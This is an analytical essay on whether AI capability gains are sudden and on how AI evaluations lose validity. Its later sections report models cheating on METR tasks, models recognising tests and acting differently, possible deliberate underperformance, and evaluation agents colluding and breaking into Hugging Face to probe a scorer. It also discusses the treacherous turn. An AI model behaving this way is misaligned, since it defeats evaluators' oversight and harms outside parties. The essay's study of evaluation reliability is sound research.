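The dispute began with jumps that appeared as language models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did clearly better. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of calculations used in training), then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 calculations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10^23 calculations (68 billion parameters).

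A run of chance-level scores can mislead people about what larger models will do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes to architecture or training that they had proposed.

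Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This definition does not require a jump, because an ability that rose steadily from zero would also qualify. The evidence of suddenness comes from their charts, which depend on the variable used to measure scale. Gopher scored above chance on MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams, with 280 billion parameters, while Chinchilla, which used a similar amount of compute, did so with 70 billion.

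### The scoring reply

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many sudden jumps in capability come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, will average p^10.

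| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Reducing the number of wrong tokens from five to two raises the exact-match score by only 11 points, while eliminating the last two adds another 89. A small test hides the early progress. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times in ten.

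Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 0.45 to 0.55 on a question with two options, its score goes from 0 to 1, but the squared error of its probability, on which the Brier score is based, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The researchers also created apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, which nobody had thought of as having emergent abilities, by counting a set of images as correct only if the network classified every image correctly.

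"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tests used those rules.

A harsh scoring rule is also not enough to explain a sudden jump. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the model's size. The exact-match score for an answer of L tokens is then e^(−L × loss). For this score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever L is. Longer answers therefore move the rise to larger models, but don't make it narrower on a logarithmic axis of model size.

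Gaps between model sizes can account for the rest of the apparent jump. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. If the loss fell in inverse proportion to size, accuracy could rise from 10% to 90% between these two models. The engineer who raised x tenfold between tests had the same problem.

### When only complete success counts

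As with the flood bank, only the pass-or-fail result matters for some purposes. One wrong token can stop a computer program from running, so people who need working programs care about exact match, and the number of wrong tokens is at best a proxy for it. For them, a sudden jump in exact match is a real jump in usefulness, even if the model's underlying improvement was smooth.

The scoring reply gives these people a way to forecast the jump. If they had seen accuracy per token rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and expected it to reach 0.95, they could have predicted an exact-match score of 0.60 on ten-token answers. But this forecast assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. With an accuracy of 0.80 per token, a model would have an exact-match score of 0.80 if each answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, but a score of zero if every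 answer contained exactly two mistakes.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss fell as models got larger, even among models that scored close to chance. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. A smooth measure can therefore show that models are improving without showing how much more they must improve to succeed at a task.

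### Where the dispute stands

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the best evidence against a pure scoring explanation. It reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese, for models saved at intermediate points in training. It plots accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score against each model's pre-training loss, which measures how well the model predicts text in general. All three began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold.

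This is a change of slope rather than a vertical jump, but the choice of score did not create it. It also suggests that pre-training loss is a better control variable than model size. Developers can forecast this loss quite well, so once they know the threshold for an ability, they can estimate when a larger model will cross it. They still have no way to know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

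Later papers have not settled whether the jumps are real. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, credits the 2022 work with making the idea of a phase transition in language models rigorous. That seems too generous, because the 2022 definition does not require suddenness. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score but gradually under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

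Part of this disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the published examples were products of the analysis, not that language models can never gain abilities suddenly. I think they were right about many of those examples, including the arithmetic ones, but the MMLU result is harder to explain this way.

Some researchers have responded by looking inside the networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of pass-or-fail scores and uses internal measurements instead, and it still reports discontinuous changes during training. The best understood example of such a change, however, involves a much simpler task than language.

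### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then learns to handle those too fairly quickly. Researchers call this grokking. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail what happens inside a small network when it groks.

Their task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

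The trained network adds by rotation. It represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by computing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is the correct sum. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1, so the network combines several, in this case 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

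Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two measures of progress. For the restricted loss, they removed everything except the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how well it still did. For the excluded loss, they removed only the five frequencies and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. They then applied both measures to saved versions of the network from earlier in training, and found three phases:

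- Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, which means that the rotation method was taking over from memory. The ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the others.
- Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network discarded what it had memorised, and its loss on new pairs suddenly dropped.

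The last phase depends on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so once that method works, weight decay removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks did not grok.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. The mechanism does develop gradually, but someone who tested the network only on new pairs would still have seen thousands of training passes without progress, then a rapid rise in accuracy.

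### What the progress measures required

Both measures depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network used, so Nanda and colleagues could use them to explain the jump afterwards, but not to warn of it during the first training run. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

Measures that require less knowledge of the task gave a weaker signal. One tracks how far the network concentrates on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. It rose sharply only in the last phase, when the jump was already under way. Measuring the total size of the weights requires no knowledge of the task, and that total fell steadily before the jump. But the fall does not show what the network is learning, or whether it is learning anything useful.

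A small change to the task can make a good measure useless. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the measure that best tracked grokking in modular addition was different from the one that worked for multiplication. Networks trained on multiplication seemed to use nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a much messier method.

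*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to using the wrong mathematical tool. On the 113-hour clock, every number except zero is a power of 3, so networks can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product, which is 2 on this clock, is 3¹². When the researchers analysed the network in terms of exponents, they again found a few clear frequencies. This orderly structure was already there, but measuring it required knowing that multiplication on the clock can be done by adding exponents.

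### Stages in reinforcement learning

Training by reward can also proceed in jumps. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a 13 × 13 grid, including the walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. They did 14 or 15 training runs for each of 12 combinations of settings.

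The networks typically kept one strategy for a long time and then changed quickly to another. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Many then learned to head for the top-left corner and to pick up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. Their regret, the gap between their average reward and the best possible one, stayed nearly level within each stage and dropped between stages. The stages depended on the settings, and with two of the 12 combinations the networks always skipped the middle stage.

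Elliott and colleagues also estimated the complexity of each strategy from how the regret changes when the network's weights are changed slightly. In 25 runs, the average estimate was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They chose the settings for these runs because those settings produced two clear transitions most often, so the runs are not typical of the whole experiment.

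Their theory gives a reason to expect sudden switches. It describes an idealised learner that assigns probabilities to strategies and updates them as it sees more episodes. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a better but more complex strategy is

n·ΔG − Δλ·ln n,

where n is the number of episodes, ΔG is the reduction in regret and Δλ is the extra complexity. Suppose Δλ is 98, the measured difference between the first two stages, and ΔG is 0.1, an invented value. The odds are then even after about 8,900 episodes, but only 1% more episodes makes them nearly 3,000 to 1. The learner changes its strategy almost at once, although the evidence accumulates evenly.

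Real networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, and nobody has shown that they must behave like this idealised learner. The experiment supports the analogy in one small environment. It also suggests that the complexity estimate is unlikely to give advance warning of a jump, because the estimate rose at the same time as the regret fell, not before.

### Collapse as tasks grow

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, kept the model fixed and made the task harder. In their main environment, a language model moves objects between rooms and containers while keeping a written record of where everything is. They varied the state size (the number of rooms, containers and items to track) and the number of conditions that link each step to the current state. They tested four values of each and ran each of the 16 combinations 100 times.

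Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at a state size of 5 and never at 20 or 40. A finer scan put the boundary at about 14. The same procedure gave about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini has a higher boundary than GPT-4o despite being smaller and generally weaker, which does not fit well with Song and Cai's claim that stronger models reach the boundary at larger state sizes. None of the four was among the strongest models of 2026.

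They contrast this collapse with a gradual accumulation of errors, and a rough calculation partly supports them. A perfect record in 100 runs suggests a true success rate of at least 97%. If each extra item added the same independent risk of failure, quadrupling the state size would lower this only to about 89%, not to zero. But the risk per item could also rise with the state size. If the total risk grew as roughly the 3.5th power of the state size, success would fall from 97% to 3% over the same range without a threshold. The main experiment doubled the state size between tests, so it cannot distinguish such a steep increase in risk from a threshold.

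The choice of environment also makes the collapse look more typical than it may be. A pilot study covered three environments, and the main experiment used the only one that met all the selection conditions, including a drop in success of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of difficulty. The other two showed related patterns, with boundaries of different shapes.

Song and Cai's most useful finding is that, in failed runs near the boundary, the model's written record of its beliefs about the world usually became unreliable before its first invalid action. They could compare this record with the true state at every step. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5's record fell from 84% three steps before its first invalid action to 68%, 51% and then 39% at the action itself. The record became unreliable before that action in 78% of these runs and at the same step in the rest, with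 a typical lead of two steps. A monitor with access to the true state could therefore give a short warning, but outside a simulation the true state is often unknown.

A sharp boundary in difficulty can also produce a jump in scores between models. If every puzzle in a test had a state size of 14, Llama-3 70B would fail most of them and GPT-4o mini would solve most. If the state sizes were spread evenly between 1 and 40, the two models' scores would differ by only about 23 percentage points.

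### How sudden gains make a smooth average

The same averaging can hide sudden gains in a general measure of AI progress. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each of which needs a different skill, and models gain each skill suddenly. If they gain the skills at random points while training compute doubles ten times, they gain about 100 per doubling, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The total score rises by about 10 percentage points per doubling, give or take 1, and looks smooth. With only ten questions, each new skill would raise the score by a visible 10 points.

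Sudden gains in individual skills can produce a smooth average score only if models gain the skills at different times. If 300 of a test's 1,000 questions depended on one shared skill, the score would jump by 30 points when models gained it. A smooth average is therefore evidence that no single skill dominates the test, but not that individual skills improve gradually.

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models do learn this way, by picking up many separate skills that they call quanta. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this an interesting hypothesis that needs more study. It could explain why overall loss falls smoothly while the ability to do some tasks appears suddenly. If a task needs ten of these skills and a model has learned a random 80% of all skills, the chance that it has all ten is about 0.8^10, or 11%. This chance follows the same curve as exact-match scores,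 but here the task itself requires every skill, whatever scoring rule the tester uses.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale, is a current example of a smooth average. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and the September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*, both from the research organisation Epoch AI, report the following rise in the best score.

| Model | Date | Index |
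|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which is a change in slope rather than a jump.

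Epoch's method also tends to make the index smooth, because it fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each test and combines the tests. The index is useful for forecasting general progress, but it could rise at the same steady rate whether the underlying abilities arrived gradually or all at once. In the example with 1,000 skills, a model that suddenly gained one dangerous ability would raise its total score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

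## AI evaluations that lost validity when models began to behave in new ways

An index that combines many tests is only as informative as those tests. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that several important AI tests had become harder to interpret because models had started to exploit the scoring, recognise when they were being tested, or act outside the tests. Many people use the result of one of these tests to forecast AI progress.

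### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and not by how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates or on times from its quality checks.
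2. The agent makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and software scores the results.
3. Language models, keyword searches and people flag attempts that may involve reward hacking. Several human reviewers then decide how to score the flagged attempts.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which this chance is 50%.

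The curve is logistic. On a logarithmic scale of human time, it can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Hill curve again, but falling instead of rising. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

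The time-horizon method assumes that the time a task takes people indicates how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

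The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors in the human times matter when someone reads a horizon literally, but they have been present from the start and do not depend on how models behave.

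Another assumption is that an agent passes a task's automatic check only if it has done the task. Its truth came to depend on how models behave. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks over the previous few months. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it changed or removed some tasks, partly because they were easy to reward-hack.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

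In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, for example, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

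The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success assumes the model could have done all of them honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Even the lowest estimate could be too high if the reviewers missed some of the cheating.

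The shape of the curve helps explain why the estimates differ so much. Suppose, for simplicity, that every task takes people the same time t, and that β = 1. The formula then gives h = t·P/(1 − P), so the horizon is proportional to the odds of success. If an agent succeeds honestly in half of its attempts, its horizon is t. The table shows how that horizon changes if reviewers change some of its other attempts from failures to successes.

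| Share of all attempts changed | New success rate | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 80% | 4 |
| 40% | 90% | 9 |
| 46% | 96% | 24 |

The last row matches the ratio between METR's highest and lowest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages show that the horizon can go from slightly uncertain to almost meaningless while cheating rises steadily. They are not estimates of how often the model cheated, because the real tasks vary in length and METR fits β to the data.

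Time horizons were much easier to estimate for earlier models. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol under the usual rule and nearly 900 times with the cheating attempts discarded. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the choice of rule moved the estimate for GPT-5.4 only from 5.7 to 13 hours, a factor of 2.3. That article is AI-generated, so its figures are less reliable than METR's own.

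METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research tasks. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are useful evidence if models cannot exploit those tests in the same way. The trend is weaker evidence, because extending it gives the same prediction whether or not the new model has departed from it.

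METR also warns that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be specific to this combination of model and tasks. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### Longer tasks and real research

METR's measurements had a second problem by then. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. This is because when a model completes nearly all the tasks in a suite, its results give little information about how long a task would have to be for the model to fail.

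METR has since extended the scale in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

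Using human judges removes the simplest way for a model to cheat, which is to exploit a scoring program. But human judges are slow and may disagree. Adding longer tasks extends the range of ability an evaluation can measure, but doesn't settle how to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

Records of real work provide a partial check on the horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, much shorter than the estimates on METR's scale.

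Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons on real tasks with estimates on METR's scale, both at a success rate of 80%. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. The estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived them from the models' scores on Epoch's index, and METR did not test the models directly.

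Some of the gap comes from how METR defines human time. Its contractors are new to each task, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert familiar with the work could be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a gap of about a factor of three at OpenAI. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, and METR says agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. Naam argues that the gap widened between June and October 2026, which would mean the horizons are gradually becoming a worse guide to real research.

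### Evaluation awareness

Evaluators use a model's behaviour in a test to predict how it will act in ordinary use. They therefore assume that the model either cannot recognise the test or behaves the same way even if it does. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

In early 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, began to see models recognise without prompting that they might be in a test. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it could be in a test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that signs of such awareness rose from 2% of cases in an early version of an experimental model to 20.6% in a later one, both saved during a single run of reinforcement learning.

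Two measurements cannot show whether the growth was smooth. The share could have risen steadily, or stayed near 2% for most of the run and then jumped. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. If training had continued for as long again, a straight line through the two points would give 39%, while an S-shaped curve on which the logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate would give about 77%.

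Results from other models do not fill in the missing data points, because the models faced different tests. Hobbhahn says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of awareness than earlier models, but that Claude Opus 4.5 ended its training at about the same level as Sonnet 4.5. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These signs have generally increased, but there is no common scale for measuring each change.

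The rise in evaluation awareness does not seem to come from one company's mistake. Opus 4.5 developed its awareness under a different training procedure from Sonnet 4.5's. In its work with OpenAI, Apollo removed training examples that mentioned being evaluated, and awareness still increased during a short training run. Hobbhahn concludes that developers should expect evaluation awareness in any modern model trained by reinforcement learning.

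### How much awareness changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines the test mainly if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo and OpenAI examined this by editing models' written reasoning. The models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed passages about a possible evaluation, and less often when the researchers inserted such passages from another transcript by the same model. The effect was statistically clear but far from total, possibly because removing the words does not remove whatever led the model to write them.

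Anthropic used a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed some of the patterns of activity inside the network that had become stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned evaluations less often and misbehaved more often. This fits the results from editing the reasoning, but suppressing a pattern may also affect the model in other ways, and Hobbhahn says that questions about causation remain.

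A calculation with invented rates shows how this would distort a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 1% when it does, and that it never suspects a test in ordinary use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured misbehaviour | True rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 1.02 |
| 20.6% | 8.1% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 1.8 |
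| 77% | 3.1% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 1.5% | 6.9 |

The measured rate falls steadily as awareness grows, with no threshold, but the ratio in the last column grows faster and faster. A developer might reasonably care more about the ratio, because a test that understates the risk by a fifth is still useful, while one that understates it sevenfold could lead someone to release an unsafe model. The developer would also see measured misbehaviour fall by 85% between the first row and the last, and could mistake this for the result of better training.

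In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it is somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious. It says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because a low rate might mean either that a model behaves well or that it has learned to avoid detection.

The awareness percentages are probably also too low, because they are based on what models write and exclude cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Hobbhahn considers a model that voices suspicion in 20% of cases and asks how far evaluators can trust the other 80%.

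A capability test can also underestimate a model that recognizes the test and deliberately does badly. thezvi suspects that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's broader biology tests showed a slight decline while one outside evaluator found large improvements. This is weak evidence, since the evaluators used different tests and other outside evaluations found mixed or modest results.

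Apollo now spends part of its time making its tests convincing. Even a realistic scenario can fail, because models have inaccurate information about the world. In one test involving a successor to an o4-mini model, the model treated any successor except GPT-5 as implausible, so the researchers had to change the whole set-up. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might make models' awareness of being tested less visible without reducing it.

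### The Hugging Face incident

Evaluators also assume that an agent stays inside the test environment and that separate attempts are independent. Both assumptions failed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

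Communication between agents would make the evaluation's statistics unreliable even if no agent had left the test environment. If 1,200 independent agents attempt a task and half succeed, the standard error of the success rate is about 1.4 percentage points. But if any two agents' results have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 agents provide only as much information as about 10 independent ones, and the standard error rises to about 16 points. The actual correlation is unknown, but one agent's discovery could have reached hundreds of others.

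An agent that learns how a scorer works could get undeserved marks on other tasks that use the same scorer, whereas stolen answers help only on the test they belong to. Replacing the questions would therefore not necessarily make the test valid again.

The experimental model from 2025 had shown signs of this interest. Hobbhahn found that its late version regularly searched its own files for the program that would grade it, and he says he had not expected to see that so soon. This behaviour suggested that agents might look for a grading program, but gave little indication that hundreds would do so together or break into another company's systems.

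The problem did not show up in the evaluation's results. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An evaluator who looks only at scores can easily miss this kind of failure, because a score measures performance on the task, not what else the agent did.

### SWE-bench Verified

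Measures can also lose validity through less dramatic changes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from open-source projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change fixes the bug. Developers used the results for years as a measure of coding ability. The results are valid for this purpose only if the problems are new to the model and any correct solution passes the tests.

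OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 showing that neither requirement held. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, and Epoch rated it flawed in September.

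The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. The figure amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. If the other problems are sound, a model that always writes correct code but never happens to satisfy the faulty tests would score about 84%.

The faulty tests were present from the beginning, but they mattered less when models were weak. Suppose the faults are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and each faulty test rejects every correct solution. If a model can solve 20% of the problems, only about 4% of its failures come from faulty tests. That share rises to about 40% for a model that can solve 80%, and to about 76% for one that can solve 95%. The benchmark therefore gradually stops measuring the difference between good models, because faulty tests cause most of their remaining failures.

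Exposure to the problems during training raises scores, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass without solving the problem. It may even pass a faulty test that rejects other correct solutions. Such tests lower scores, so the two errors partly cancel, and a total score can look plausible even when both are large. The auditors had to examine individual problems to find the errors.

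Similar faults are common in tests of AI agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the flight-booking tasks. This error did not depend on any new behaviour, and an evaluator could have found it from the start by testing such an agent.

### Which of these failures were sudden

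The time horizon is the best candidate for a sudden failure. If the figures for GPT-5.4 are right, its horizon changed by a factor of 2.3 depending on how cheating was treated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, less than three months later, the factor was at least 24. Under METR's usual rule, the horizon had only doubled between the two models, from 5.7 to 11.3 hours, after doubling between six and seven times since GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes. Someone who could accept threefold but not twentyfold uncertainty therefore lost a usable measure within one doubling, which is about a seventh of the range already tested, counted in doublings.

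The failure counts as sudden on a logarithmic axis, which is appropriate here because people expect horizons to keep doubling. It would not count as sudden on a linear axis, because the last step was as large as everything before it.

It is also doubtful that greater capability caused the failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. METR had published horizons for both of those models, and its policy is to publish only estimates it can stand behind. If equally capable models can be measured reliably, a model's tendency to cheat matters as well as its ability. That tendency may depend on details of training that capability charts don't show.

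SWE-bench Verified failed gradually, at least with respect to its faulty tests. People quickly changed their opinion of the benchmark after the audit, but it was almost as unreliable the day before the audit. The gap between METR's horizons and real research also seems to be widening gradually, although the records from OpenAI and Google cover too short a period to show whether this will continue.

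The Hugging Face attack was fast, taking about three days, but a single incident is not enough to tell whether it was sudden in the sense used here. It does not show how the agents' behaviour changes with their capability, number or ability to communicate. To find out, evaluators would have to run similar tests, securely contained, with weaker agents or smaller groups.

The missing evidence would be easier to collect for evaluation awareness, because developers already save many versions of a model during training. If they gave the same tests to twenty versions instead of two, they could see whether awareness rose steadily from 2% to 20.6% or jumped, and whether behaviour changed at the same point.

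## The argument that AI evaluations will fail suddenly, premise by premise

The tests that lost validity in 2025 and 2026 did so at different speeds and for different reasons. Some researchers had argued years earlier that failures of this kind were coming and that the worst of them would be sudden. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Researchers validated today's measures while certain mechanisms, such as cheating or deliberate concealment, had little effect on the results.
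2. More capable models will acquire these mechanisms.
3. The mechanisms will take effect quickly compared with the interval between evaluations.
4. The measures themselves will not show that anything has changed.

If all four premises are true, some measures will fail suddenly, and evaluators will find out from something other than the scores. If the premise about speed is false, a measure could fail gradually without anyone noticing, as with the growing effect of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators could notice a sudden failure if the last premise is false, like the cheating that METR's reviewers caught in GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four about a 41% chance. That figure applies to a single measure, but developers rely on dozens, and a sudden failure in just one important measure could do harm.

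### Where the argument comes from

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the most detailed version of this argument. *Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from another. In this analogy, moving from testing a weak AI to having a stronger one act in the world amounts to switching barrels.

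Any two situations differ somehow, so the argument needs a reason to think that this difference matters. Arbital gives three:

- A more capable AI chooses from more options, and the option it likes best may no longer be good for people.
- The AI may realise that its preferences differ from its programmers' and behave well until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn.
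- Heavier computation may push part of the system into strange behaviour. For example, the AI might start to consider tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which then dominate its decisions.

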